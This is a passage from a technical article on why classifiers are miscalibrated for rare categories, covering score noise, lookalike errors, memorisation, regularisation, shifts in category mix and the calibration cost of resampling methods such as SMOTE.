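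Schwinger and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their split. They defined rare species by the number of samples in the test recordings, without regard to the training data. Any grouping by test counts makes the rare group look more overconfident than it is. Schwinger and colleagues also suspect that limited samples bias the per-species errors, but small samples usually inflate ECE, so that bias can't explain why rare species had the lowest values.

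## Why few training examples make high confidence unreliable

The bird and medical-code results show how a measure can hide wrong confidence in rare labels, but they don't explain why the confidence is wrong. One possible reason is that the mix of categories a classifier is used on differs from the mix it was trained on. Even if the mix stays the same, confidence in a rare category can be wrong because the classifier was trained on few examples of it and because the category has a low base rate.

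### Noisy scores and a low base rate

The score that a classifier gives an item depends on the examples it happened to learn from. If someone trains it again on a new sample from the same source, the same item will get a somewhat different score. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, who study events such as wars, give the variance of the estimates for logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted features and passes the sum through a sigmoid. With no features at all, only a base rate p to estimate from n items, their formula reduces to

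variance of the estimated log-odds ≈ 1 / (n × p × (1 − p))

For a rare category, the variance of the estimated log-odds is roughly 1 divided by the number of examples. With 20 examples among 1,000 items the standard error is 0.23, and with 2,000 among 100,000 it is 0.02, although the base rate is 2% in both cases. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, uses the same two cases to argue that the problem is the small number of rare cases, not their small share. Classifiers with many features have noisier scores because each weight adds error.

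To see what noise does to a stated 0.9, suppose that each item has a true log-odds L of belonging to a category. Across items, L follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 3. The classifier's score is S = L + noise, where the noise is independent of L and has a standard deviation of 1.5, and the classifier reports the sigmoid of S. A stated 0.9 then means a score of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. For two normal distributions, Bayes' rule gives the true log-odds of items with that score:

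mean of L given S = m + w × (S − m), with w = 3² / (3² + 1.5²) = 0.8

variance of L given S = w × 1.5² = 1.8

The true log-odds therefore lie, on average, a fifth of the way from the score back to the centre m. For a score of 2.20, their mean is 0.8 × 2.20 = 1.76 in a category centred on 0 (base rate 50%), and 1.76 − 0.2 × 7 = 0.36 in a category centred on −7 (base rate about 2.3%).

The share of right answers is the average of the sigmoid over this distribution. A common approximation divides the mean by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance, and then applies the sigmoid. With a stated confidence of 0.9 and the same amount of noise for both categories, it gives 79.3% for the frequent category and 56.8% for the rare one. Numerical integration gives 79.1% and 56.6%.

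The difference comes from regression to the mean. Very few items have a true log-odds of 2.20 for the rare category, while many have somewhat lower values. A score of 2.20 is therefore more likely to come from an item with a lower true value and an error that raised its score.

If rarer categories also have noisier scores, the gap widens quickly. The share of right answers at a stated 0.9 is:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Centre 0 (base rate 50%) | Centre −7 (base rate 2.3%) |
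|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 79% | 57% |
| 2.5 | 69% | 27% |

With very little noise, the base rate hardly matters. But at higher noise levels, predictions with the same stated confidence can be correct 89% of the time for a frequent category with noise of 0.5 and only 27% of the time for a rare category with noise of 2.5.

The calculation assumes that the classifier outputs its noisy score unadjusted. Shrinking every score towards the centre by the right amount, and allowing for the remaining spread, would make the classifier calibrated despite the noise. Training encourages this to some extent because confident mistakes incur a high loss, but the right amount of shrinkage is hard to learn from a handful of examples.

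### Confident mistakes on common items

Rare categories also suffer from mistakes that no amount of retraining on similar data would average out, such as a house cat that looks like a lynx from a certain angle. Suppose that 1,000 of a million items belong to a rare category. A classifier finds 800 of them with high confidence, and it mistakes 0.05% of all other items for the rare category with equally high confidence. The last column shows a classifier with the same two rates and a category a hundred times as common:

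| | Rare category | Frequent category |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the category | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Found with high confidence | 800 | 80,000 |
| Other items mistaken for it | 500 | 450 |
| Share of these answers that are right | 62% | 99.4% |

The share of a classifier's predictions of a category that are correct is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)), where r is the share of the category's items it finds, f is the share of other items it mistakes for the category, and p is the category's base rate. If the classifier assigns these predictions a confidence of 0.95, it is overconfident by 33 percentage points for the rare category and slightly underconfident for the frequent one. For 90% of its rare-category predictions to be correct, it could mistake only 89 of the 999,000 other items for that category, or about one in 11,000.

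A large training set would correct the classifier's confidence but not its mistakes. A million training items with the same mix would include 500 lookalikes and 800 recognizable members of the rare category. A classifier that can't tell the two apart gets the lowest loss by giving each of these items a 0.62 probability of belonging to the rare category.

A training set of 10,000 items would contain about five lookalikes and eight recognizable rare items. A large network can learn to separate those 13 by some accidental detail, such as the background of each photograph, which won't help it classify new items. With 2,000 training items, the expected number of lookalikes is one, and more than a third of such samples would contain none, so the classifier would have no examples from which to learn to lower its confidence.

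Label errors matter more for rare categories because they make up a larger share of the examples. If annotators wrongly assign 0.05% of the other items to the rare category, they add 500 false examples to 1,000 real ones, so a third of the examples labeled as that category are wrong. The same error rate adds only 450 false examples to the frequent category's 100,000 real ones.

Wrong labels in the test data can make the diagram overstate or understate overconfidence. Suppose the annotators miss a random tenth of the true rare items. Of the 1,300 answers for the rare category, 720 would then count as right, or 55% instead of 62%. If the annotators instead mislabel 300 of the 500 lookalikes as the rare category, 1,100 answers would count as right, or 85%, and the diagram would show an overconfidence of 10 points instead of the real 33. Anyone who suspects such errors can have experts re-check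 a random sample of the confident answers for the rare category, which is much less work than checking a million labels.

### Memorised training examples

A classifier with enough adjustable weights can get every training item right, including items it would have misclassified if it hadn't trained on them. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) explains why this hurts the smaller of two categories more.

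In the model, each item is a list of d numbers. Minority items are normally distributed around a point μ and majority items around −μ, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The minority makes up a share π of the data. The classifier computes a score f(x) = ⟨x, β⟩ + β₀, where ⟨x, β⟩ is a sum of the item's numbers weighted by β, β has length 1, and β₀ is a constant called the intercept. It predicts "minority" when the score is positive. The theory studies the support vector machine, which chooses β and β₀ to make the margin κ as large as possible, where every training item's score is at least κ on the correct side of zero. Logistic regression ends up with the same direction β when a straight boundary can separate the training data perfectly.

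The results hold for large data sets with a fixed ratio of items to features, n/d. If this ratio is below a critical value, a perfect boundary almost certainly exists. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the learned direction and the true one, and G a standard normal variable. If a positive sign stands for "on the correct side", the scores of new items are distributed like

ρ‖μ‖ + β₀ + G for the minority, and ρ‖μ‖ − β₀ + G for the majority

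The scores of training items follow the same curves, except that every value below the margin κ becomes exactly κ. Training has pushed the difficult items up to the margin, so the categories no longer overlap in the training data, though they still overlap in new data.

This truncation affects the minority more because β₀ is negative when the minority is small, so minority scores lie closer to zero and more of them fall below the margin. Lyu and colleagues also describe a shared "overfitting budget", which limits the average squared push over all training items to at most (1 − ρ²) × d/n. Pushing the items of a small category adds little to that average, so the largest margin comes from pushing minority items disproportionately hard.

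Lyu and colleagues' main simulation has 10,000 training items, 4,000 features, a minority share of 15% and a distance ‖μ‖ of 1.75. They report that truncation affects more than half of the minority's training scores. Solving their equations for these settings gives 61% for the minority and 18% for the majority. The classifier labels every training item correctly, but it misclassifies 25% of new minority items and 3% of new majority items. When new items are grouped by the classifier's answer, as a reliability diagram requires, "minority" is right 81% of the time and "majority" 96%.

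The confidence of these answers depends on the length of β, which the theory fixes at 1. When a network trains for a long time on separable data, β keeps growing, as Lyu and colleagues point out, so the network's confidence keeps rising. If the confidence approaches 1 everywhere, the overconfidence approaches the error rate, which is 19 points for minority answers and 4 points for majority answers.

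Lyu and colleagues also found the truncated curves in real data. They fitted linear classifiers to gene activity in blood cells, photographs from CIFAR-10, and film reviews, with minority shares of 20%, 10% and 2%. For the photographs and reviews, they used features from an existing neural network. The photograph classifier had 512 features but only about 55 minority images to learn from. The extension of the theory to more than two categories is a conjecture, which experiments with three categories support.

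Lyu and colleagues also drew reliability diagrams for increasingly imbalanced data sets, with 1,000 items, 500 features and ‖μ‖ = 1. As the minority class shrank, its predicted probabilities became more inflated. They found the same trend in two other simulated settings and in the film reviews.

These diagrams look like direct evidence that memorisation makes rare categories overconfident, but they are weaker than that. Lyu and colleagues drew the main series for a rebalanced classifier, which shifts the boundary so that both categories have the same error rate and thereby sets β₀ to zero. The score then contains no trace of the minority's base rate. According to the theory, an item with score s has true log-odds of

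2ρ‖μ‖ × (s − β₀) + log(π/(1 − π))

while the classifier states log-odds of s. Solving the equations for the settings of the main series gives these shares of right answers at a stated 0.9:

| Minority share | Classifier | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | with or without rebalancing | 93% |
| 10% | without rebalancing | 74% |
| 10% | with rebalancing | 51% |

About half of the drop from 93% to 51% comes from the rebalancing. The rest remains when the classifier trains on the data without rebalancing.

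Lyu and colleagues also found that, for the rebalanced classifier with a fixed minority share of up to about 25%, the calibration error falls as the number of training items per feature rises. They checked this numerically but did not prove it. Since the base rate stays the same, only the amount of data can explain the improvement.

### Pulling scores toward the base rate

Scarce data can also make a classifier's confidence too low. King and Zeng warn that logistic regression can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events, and that the bias can matter even with thousands of observations. One of their data sets has 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, and the pair was at war in 1,042 (0.34%) of them. Leitgöb (2019), in *Analysis of Rare Events*, adds that the bias may be much larger in rare-event data than in balanced data of the same size.

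King and Zeng trace the underestimation to two errors that both lower the estimated probability of a rare event. The estimated weights are biased, and the probability is computed from the best estimate alone, as if it were certain. Suppose the estimated log-odds of a war are −4, with a standard error of 1. The sigmoid of −4 is 1.8%, but averaging the sigmoid over the likely values of the log-odds gives 2.8%, because an error upwards changes the probability far more than an equally large error downwards. At +4, the same averaging lowers the probability from 98.2% to 97.2%. Ignoring uncertainty makes small probabilities too small and large ones too large, so the second error is compatible with overconfidence at 0.9.

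The bias in the weights is usually smaller than the noise. In the model without features, the bias lowers the log-odds by about 1/(2k) for a category with k examples, while the standard error is about 1/√k. With five examples, the bias is about 0.1 and the standard error is about 0.45. The bias can be larger in models with features, and King and Zeng give simulated cases where it is as large as some of the effects that researchers report. But if the intercept is free, the bias can't lower every probability at once, because the probabilities that logistic regression predicts for the training examples always add up to the number of events among them.

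Regularisation can produce much stronger underconfidence. It adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss, which limits memorisation but also holds back scores that deserve to be high. As an illustration, take a feature that occurs only in items of one rare category, so that it identifies the category with certainty. Without the feature, the log-odds are −7. Training chooses the feature's weight w to minimise the usual loss plus a penalty of w²/2. With k examples, the best weight satisfies

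k × (1 − p) = w, where p is the sigmoid of w − 7

| Examples with the feature | Weight | Stated probability | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 | 36% | 100% |
| 100 | 9.3 | 91% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 99% | 100% |

The evidence is equally conclusive in all three rows, but with ten examples the reduction in loss is too small to justify a larger weight. The classifier may then never choose the rare category, in which case only a class-wise diagram shows the fault. Stopping training early has a similar effect because the weights have less time to grow. Something similar may explain the underconfidence on infrequent tags that Kranzlein and colleagues mention.

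Wallace and Dahabreh (2014), in *Improving class probability estimates for imbalanced data*, reported that decision trees, which sort items by a series of yes-or-no questions, also underestimate the probabilities of minority categories. More recent work on trees contradicts this as a general rule. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, simulated data with known true probabilities and let each tree grow until it made no errors on its million training items. They then divided the tree's average predicted probability for the minority by the average true probability, on another million items:

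| Minority share | 49.8% | 30.5% | 16.0% | 6.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted / true | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.16 |

A ratio of 1.23 means that the tree predicts the rare category 23% more often than it occurs. Such a tree gives only probabilities of 0 and 1, so every time it predicts the rare category, its stated confidence is 1. Yet at most 81% of those predictions could be right, even if the tree found every true case.

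The size of the effect depended on the data. With normally distributed features, the ratio never exceeded 1.04. In real wildfire data, Phelps and colleagues found signs of bias in both directions, depending on the software and the features. They do not explain why their results disagree with earlier studies. One possible reason is that trees that stop growing early average over many training examples at the end of each branch, which pulls their probabilities toward the base rate, as a penalty does, whereas a fully grown tree has memorised its examples.

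### Experiments on imbalance and unusual items

Xenopoulos and colleagues varied the imbalance directly in simulated data with ten categories. One category made up 10%, 50% or 90% of all items, and the other nine shared the rest equally. Each item had 20 features, ten informative and ten noise. They trained a small neural network on half of the items, in their natural proportions, and tested it on the other half.

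The curve for the dominant category stayed close to the diagonal in all three cases. The curves for the other nine dropped below it as the imbalance grew, which means overconfidence. Each of those curves must be noisy at the highest imbalance, when a category has only 1.1% of the items, but chance is unlikely to move so many of them in the same direction. (Evening out the training data by resampling made the overconfidence worse, and Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2025), in *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models*, also found overestimated risks after such corrections.)

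The base rate and the number of examples changed together, so the experiment can't show which was responsible for the overconfidence. To separate them, one could keep each category's share at 1.1% and vary the total number of training items. If the curves for the rare categories moved up to the diagonal as the data grew, the number of examples would be the cause.

Yuksekgonul, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, studied unusual items as well as rare categories. They call an item atypical if it doesn't resemble the training examples of any category. Using the features that a network computes just before its final scores, they fitted a normal distribution to each category's training examples and measured how probable a new item was under the best-fitting distribution. Among predictions with similar confidence, those for atypical items were right less often and more overconfident.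 This held for image classifiers trained on the same number of examples of every category, so a low base rate can't explain it.

They also prove a version of this for logistic regression with two equally common categories and normally distributed features. If the true weights are small and the number of features is a fixed fraction of the number of training items, the average overconfidence rises from each group of items to the next more atypical one. The gap between groups also grows as the sample shrinks. The noise calculation suggests that this happens because an error in the weights changes an item's score by the error times the item's features, which makes scores noisier for items far from the centre of the data.

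The evidence on atypical items is a valid test of calibration, because anyone can compute how atypical an item is before knowing the right answer. It applies indirectly to rare categories, because 15 training images show few of the ways a category's members can look. Many new members will therefore be unlike any image the classifier was trained on.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' direct evidence on rare categories is much weaker. They trained networks on long-tailed versions of three image collections and report lower accuracy and more overconfidence on items from rarer categories. However, they grouped the test items by true category, and they attribute the result to the networks' tendency to overpredict the frequent categories. Their test sets were also balanced, unlike the training data. The result shows that the networks missed many rare items, but not that predictions of a rare category,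 such as "lynx" with 0.9 confidence, were wrong more than one time in ten.

### What each cause looks like in a diagram

Noise combined with a low base rate produces a sagging curve in the class-wise diagram. For the category centred on −7, with noise of 1.5, the points would be:

| Stated probability | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share right | 26% | 45% | 57% | 85% |

The curve is furthest from the diagonal around 0.8 and comes back towards it near 1. For the category centred on 0, the curve is above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. Training the classifier several times on different samples can show whether noise is the cause. If it is, the scores for the same test items will vary a lot between versions, and so will many of the confident mistakes.

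Confident mistakes on lookalikes persist after such retraining. In the diagram, they appear as a point at high confidence well below the diagonal, while the points at lower confidence may lie close to it. The wrong answers are also less scattered than with noise, since most come from one or two common categories that resemble the rare one. Label errors can produce a similar pattern or hide it, so the labels of those items should be rechecked before the mistakes are attributed to the classifier.

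Memorisation pushes nearly all confidences up to 1. The reliability diagram for rare categories then consists mostly of its last bin, whose height is the share of correct predictions. In a diagram of the training data, the same bin is at or near 100%. This gap is smaller for frequent categories. In the simulation by Lyu and colleagues, it would be 4 points instead of 19.

If regularisation keeps the scores low, the points lie above the diagonal and the high-confidence bins are almost empty. Weakening the regularisation should then move the predictions to the right. It also makes it easier for the network to memorise the training examples, so the points may end up below the diagonal.

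The effects of the noise and the penalty can cancel each other. In the noise example, the penalty would have to lower a typical stated confidence of 0.9 to about 0.57, and the rare band would then look calibrated at that level. But the balance depends on the number of training examples, so it may hold for categories with 50 examples but not for those with 5.

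## What happens when rare categories are more or less common in use than in training

Noise, lookalikes and memorised examples can make a classifier's confidence in a rare category inaccurate even when each category is as common in use as in training. If the category frequencies change, even a perfectly calibrated classifier becomes miscalibrated. A short formula gives the size of this error if the distribution of items within each category stays the same.

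### How base rates change the odds

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item x belongs to category k are the product of two ratios:

P(k | x) / P(not k | x) = [P(x | k) / P(x | not k)] × [π / (1 − π)]

Here π is the category's base rate. The first ratio compares how common items like x are inside and outside the category. The second, called the prior odds, depends only on the base rate. If the base rate changes from π to π′ and nothing else does, the first ratio stays the same, so

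new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

On the log-odds scale, the change adds the same constant for every item.

If a classifier learns from equal numbers of two categories, but one of them makes up only 1% of items in use, the prior odds of that category fall from 1 to 1/99. A stated confidence of 0.9 in that category means odds of 9 to 1. Dividing by 99 gives odds of 1 to 11, so the answer is right only 8.3% of the time. If a classifier is instead calibrated where the category makes up 1% of items, then tested on equal numbers of both, the odds are multiplied by 99. A stated confidence of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, which become 99 to 1, so the answer is right 99% of the time.

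| Stated probability | True share if trained at 50% and used at 1% | True share if trained at 1% and tested at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 99.99% |

The log-odds are off by 4.6 in every row of both columns, even though the columns look very different. The rule also explains an earlier example, in which deleting half of a category cut the odds that its 0.8 answers were correct from 4 to 2, lowering their accuracy to 67%.

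With any number of categories, one multiplies each category's probability by π′ₖ/πₖ, its share in use divided by its share in training, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a network learned from 500 images of one category and 5 of another, and gives a new image probabilities of 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. If both categories are equally common in use, the corrected ratio is 0.9/500 to 0.1/5, and the first category's probability falls from 90% to about 8%.

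The rule assumes that items within a category look the same before and after the change. This holds if someone deletes images of a category at random, but fails if lynxes become more common because the cameras have moved to a snowy region, or if a disease spreads in a milder form with different symptoms. The two-category version also assumes that all the other categories keep their proportions to each other. The classifier must be calibrated for the old mix, and someone must know the new base rate. Assuming a base rate of 2% when the true rate is 1% roughly doubles the corrected odds.

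### Long-tailed training and balanced tests

Researchers often train image classifiers on long-tailed data and test them on the same number of images from each category, so that every category counts equally towards accuracy. The second column of the table covers calibration in this case.

The lynx classifier from earlier shows the effect. It was perfectly calibrated on a mix of 180 lynxes and 9,920 cats, and it recognised 44% of the lynxes. On a test set of 10,000 lynxes and 10,000 cats of the same kind, it would on average do as follows:

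| Answer | Confidence | Share right in the original mix | Answers in the balanced test | Share right in the balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lynx" | 0.8 | 80% | 4,464 | 99.5% |
| "cat" | 0.99 | 99% | 15,536 | 64% |

Its accuracy is 72%, its mean confidence 95% and its ECE 0.31, although the classifier itself hasn't changed. It looks overconfident overall, even more so for the frequent category, and underconfident for the rare one. (The table groups predictions by answer, so this isn't the artefact of sorting by true category.)

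In *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2021), Zhong, Cui and colleagues trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, which is balanced, and on CIFAR-100-LT, a version with 500 images in the largest category and 5 in the smallest. With balanced training, the network got 70.7% of the test images right and had an ECE of 12.2%. With long-tailed training, it got 39.0% right and had an ECE of 38.1%. Zhong and colleagues concluded that long-tailed data makes networks more overconfident. They add that this affects the head and medium categories more than the tail, but the plot they cite shows only how high the predicted probabilities were, not how often the answers were right.

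Chen and Su likewise describe such networks as more overconfident for head categories. Their main tables give errors only for whole test sets, so they don't show how large the difference between head and tail was. The rule predicts more overconfidence for head categories even if the network has no fault, because head categories are less common in the balanced test than in training and tail categories are more common. The finding is therefore poor evidence about calibration for head and tail categories in use, where tail categories are usually still rare.

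Xu, Chai and Yuan (2021), in *Towards Calibrated Model for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition from Prior Perspective*, ran the experiment that comes closest to measuring the effect of the mix. During training, they added the logarithm of each category's base rate to its score before the softmax, and they left this term out during testing. The added term accounts for the base rates, so the network's own scores only have to learn what the images look like. Without the term, those scores suit a balanced mix. The ECE of ResNet-32 on balanced test sets, in percent, was:

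| Training data | Largest to smallest category | Chen and Su, standard training | Xu and colleagues, standard training | Xu and colleagues, with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 10:1 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 100:1 | 21.8 | 20.5 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 10:1 | 20.4 | 22.9 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100:1 | not tested | 38.2 | 24.3 |

The compensation removed 14 of the 38 points of calibration error in the setting that Zhong and colleagues used, and nearly half of the error on CIFAR-10-LT at 100:1. At 10:1 it removed only about a sixth and a quarter of the error on the two datasets, respectively. These are rough estimates of how much error the change in category mix explains, because compensation also changes what the network learns. For example, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT rose from 38.3% to 43.5%.

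Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that the mismatch accounts for a smaller share of the error on this benchmark. They also tested two methods that train the network normally and then adjust its last layer on a balanced sample of the training images. This should remove the mismatch with the balanced test, but the ECE fell only from 38.1% to 29.5% with one method and to 36.3% with the other. The network had probably memorised most of the training images by then, in which case showing it the rare ones more often would change little. On ImageNet-LT, the same two methods lowered the ECE of a larger network from 13.7% to 9.0% and 4.9%, so the mismatch may account for a third to two thirds of the error.

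On CIFAR-100-LT, then, most of the overconfidence seems to have other causes. The long-tailed version has about 11,000 training images instead of 50,000, which by itself makes memorisation easier. Even the network with balanced training was overconfident by 12 points.

Classifiers can also be underconfident. One that Zhong and colleagues trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, was underconfident on iNaturalist 2018, with an ECE of 9.4%.

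Chen and Su made a more direct comparison by drawing reliability diagrams for the same network on a long-tailed validation set and a balanced test set. The overconfidence was worse on the balanced set. Apart from chance, the sets differed only in their mix of categories. However, Chen and Su's correction method assumes that P(k | x) is the same in both sets and that only the frequency of different images changes. This contradicts the prior-odds rule. The makers of CIFAR-10-LT discarded images according to their category, which changes P(k | x) for every image that could belong to more than one category. If Chen and Su's assumption were true, a network that gave the correct probabilities for the long-tailed data would need no correction for the balanced test.

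A change in the mix of categories matters less when the task is easy. On a long-tailed version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Chen and Su found an ECE of 2.5% at 100:1, compared with 21.8% on CIFAR-10-LT. If a network is almost certain of every digit, and correct, it will still be almost certain after a shift of a few units in log-odds.

Newer networks still have this problem. In *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026) tested five network designs, including two vision transformers. Before any correction, the networks' ECE was 8% to 11% after training on the full CIFAR-100, 19% to 24% on the version with a 10:1 imbalance, and 46% to 53% at 100:1. The larger transformer had the highest error each time. These experiments don't separate the effect of the category mix from that of having fewer images.

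Chakraborty and colleagues' results conflict with Chen and Su's on how much a standard one-parameter recalibration helps. Chen and Su report that, at 10:1, it cut the ECE of ResNet-32 from 20.4% to 2.5%. For Chakraborty and colleagues' networks, it lowered ECE by at most about one point.

Some training methods aim directly for calibration on the balanced test. Label-aware smoothing, the main proposal of Zhong and colleagues, lowers the network's target probability from 1 to 0.6 for the largest category in CIFAR-100-LT and to 0.9 for the smallest. Together with two other changes, this lowered the ECE from 36.3% to 4.8%. But a classifier calibrated on the balanced test will be underconfident about frequent categories if they are as common in use as they were in training.

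A balanced test set can still show how well a classifier is calibrated for another mix of categories if each test item is weighted by its category's base rate in use divided by that category's base rate in the test set. For the lynx classifier, this restores the original 80% and 99%. The estimate for the rare category is imprecise, though, because it depends almost entirely on how many of the "lynx" answers were cats. In the balanced test, only about 20 of 4,464 were. By chance that number could easily have been 11 or 29, which would have made the estimate 88% or 74% instead of 80%.

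### Changing the mix on purpose

People who train classifiers for rare categories often create the same mismatch deliberately. Random undersampling discards items from the majority category, and random oversampling repeats items from the minority. SMOTE, a method from 2002, creates synthetic minority items at random points on the line between a real minority item and one of its nearest neighbours in the same category. Reweighting keeps the data unchanged but counts errors on rare items more heavily. For most training losses, giving an item a weight of 10 has the same effect as including it ten times.

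These methods are very common. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted 34,416 works that cite the original SMOTE paper, half of them from outside computer science.

If a category has a base rate of π in use but makes up half the training data, the rule predicts that the model's log-odds for it will be too high by log((1 − π)/π). This error is 4.6 for a base rate of 1%, 2.2 for 10% and 0.85 for 30%. Partial rebalancing causes a smaller error, such as 3.2 when a 1% category makes up a fifth of the training data.

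The best-controlled test comes from van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They simulated 24 scenarios, with 2,500 or 5,000 training items, between 3 and 24 features, and an event that occurred in 1%, 10% or 30% of cases. For each scenario they generated 2,000 training sets, fitted logistic regression with and without rebalancing, and tested it on 100,000 items in which the event kept its original frequency. Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant one must add to the predicted log-odds to make the predicted probabilities right on average. A negative intercept means the predicted probabilities are too high.

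Without rebalancing, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. With undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, they were −4.5 or lower for the 1% event, −2.1 or lower for the 10% event and −0.7 or lower for the 30% event. These limits are close to what the rule predicts. Rebalancing didn't improve the AUC, which is the probability that a random case with the event gets a higher score than a random case without it.

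The same pattern appeared in data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, of which 20% were malignant. The rule predicts an intercept of −1.44, and the rebalanced models had intercepts between −1.32 and −1.50. When such a model gives a 50% risk of cancer, the real risk is roughly 20%. Using these models to operate on every woman with a predicted risk above 30% would have scored worse than operating on nobody, on a measure that weighs unnecessary treatments against necessary ones.

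Carriero and colleagues extended such simulations to several machine learning algorithms in 2025. According to the summary in *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026), models without rebalancing were consistently at least as well calibrated as rebalanced models, and standard recalibration didn't fully correct the rebalanced models' calibration.

Andersen and colleagues then retrained models for ten clinical tasks, covering 605,842 real patients in total, on the original data and after each of the three kinds of resampling. All resampling aimed for equal numbers of cases and non-cases, while the test data kept its natural mix. Every kind of resampling lowered the median AUC by 0.01 or less and worsened the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080.

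Many researchers would not notice this miscalibration because they resample the whole data set before splitting it into training and test data. From a random sample of 300 applications of SMOTE, Intharah and colleagues estimate that this happens in 37% of applications. The test set then has the same artificial mix of categories as the training set, and may contain synthetic items that lie between training items. A reliability diagram for such a test set can look excellent even if the classifier is badly overconfident in use.

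### When the formula repairs the damage

Because the rule gives the size of the shift, one can undo it without new labelled data by subtracting log((1 − π)/π) from the predicted log-odds. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, the equivalent step of refitting only the intercept on the original training data brought the median back to between −0.07 and 0.03, except for standard logistic regression with 24 features after undersampling. That model was trained on only about 25 events and 25 non-events and often did not reach a stable solution.

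A constant shift can't correct every error. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent oversampling, also made the probabilities too extreme, so even after the shift, high probabilities were too high and low ones too low.

The clinical results of Andersen and colleagues show where the formula stops working. The table compares the intercepts they found with what the rule predicts:

| Task and model | Share of cases | Predicted by the rule | After undersampling | After oversampling | After SMOTE |
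|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

Undersampling follows the rule to within about 0.25 in all four tasks. Oversampling and SMOTE follow it for logistic regression but can differ from it greatly for boosted trees, which combine hundreds of small decision trees. In the last row, subtracting the 3.03 that the rule predicts for SMOTE would change a predicted probability of 0.5 to 0.05, whereas the fitted correction would change it to 0.41.

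The rule doesn't hold for all the other tasks. For low blood sugar in the coming week, the intercepts of boosted trees were around −1, not the −2.2 expected from the rule. The cardiovascular death task can't be used to test the rule, because even the model trained on the original data had an intercept of −3.3.

The formula assumes that a classifier has learned the probabilities of the rebalanced data. Logistic regression can do little to fit the extra minority items except raise its scores for all items. A flexible model can instead raise its scores in small regions around the copies or synthetic points and leave its other scores almost unchanged. The results for sepsis deaths fit this explanation, since the boosted trees had only three features (age, sex and number of sepsis episodes) and their intercepts matched the rule almost exactly after all three kinds of resampling.

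Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested the formula on boosted trees after SMOTE, using five public data sets with imbalances from 1.9:1 to 70:1. The formula did not improve the ECE, which went from 0.090 to 0.096, and on one data set it more than doubled, from 0.035 to 0.082. Isotonic regression fitted to held-out data lowered it to 0.026. Liu attributes the formula's failure to SMOTE changing what minority items look like in the training data, which violates the formula's assumption. That is probably part of the reason, but logistic regression follows the formula after SMOTE, so the type of model must matter too.

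Averaged over boosted trees and random forests, Liu found an ECE of 0.052 without rebalancing, 0.058 with reweighting, 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with oversampling and 0.186 with undersampling. The small effect of reweighting isn't necessarily general, because Liu grew the random forests until every branch ended in a single category, and weights can't change the proportions in such a branch. Reweighting did far more harm to rare topics in the news experiment of Henning and colleagues.

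Undersampling raised the expected calibration error (ECE) most on the data set with the 70:1 imbalance, from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training set of about 50 items, because a balanced random sample of the same size gave almost the same error, 0.397. But that sample has the same artificial mix of categories as the undersampled data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the mix from the effect of the training set's size. A model that had learned nothing and always predicted 0.5 would have an ECE of 0.486 on this data set from the change of mix alone.

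The formula can fail even with undersampling, where it ought to work best because the look of each category is unchanged. Phelps and colleagues used records of human-caused wildfires in part of Alberta, where a fire occurred in only 0.06% of the combinations of place and day. They trained random forests on all the fires and 1% to 10% of the other records, corrected the probabilities with the formula, and added them up to predict the number of fires in 2012 to 2016. The total shouldn't depend on how the forest was set up, but the largest was more than 40% above the smallest when they varied the sampling rate and the number of features each split could choose from.

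Phelps and colleagues advise against using the formula for tree-based models after undersampling, and recommend corrections fitted to data instead. For a rare category, the formula can turn a small error in a probability near 1 into a large error near the middle of the scale. In a simulation with a sampling rate of 3%, the highest probability from one forest was 0.952 and the highest from another was 0.984. After the correction, these became 0.373 and 0.649. The gap widened because the formula works on odds, which were about 20 for the first forest and 62 for the second.

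### What rebalancing is good for

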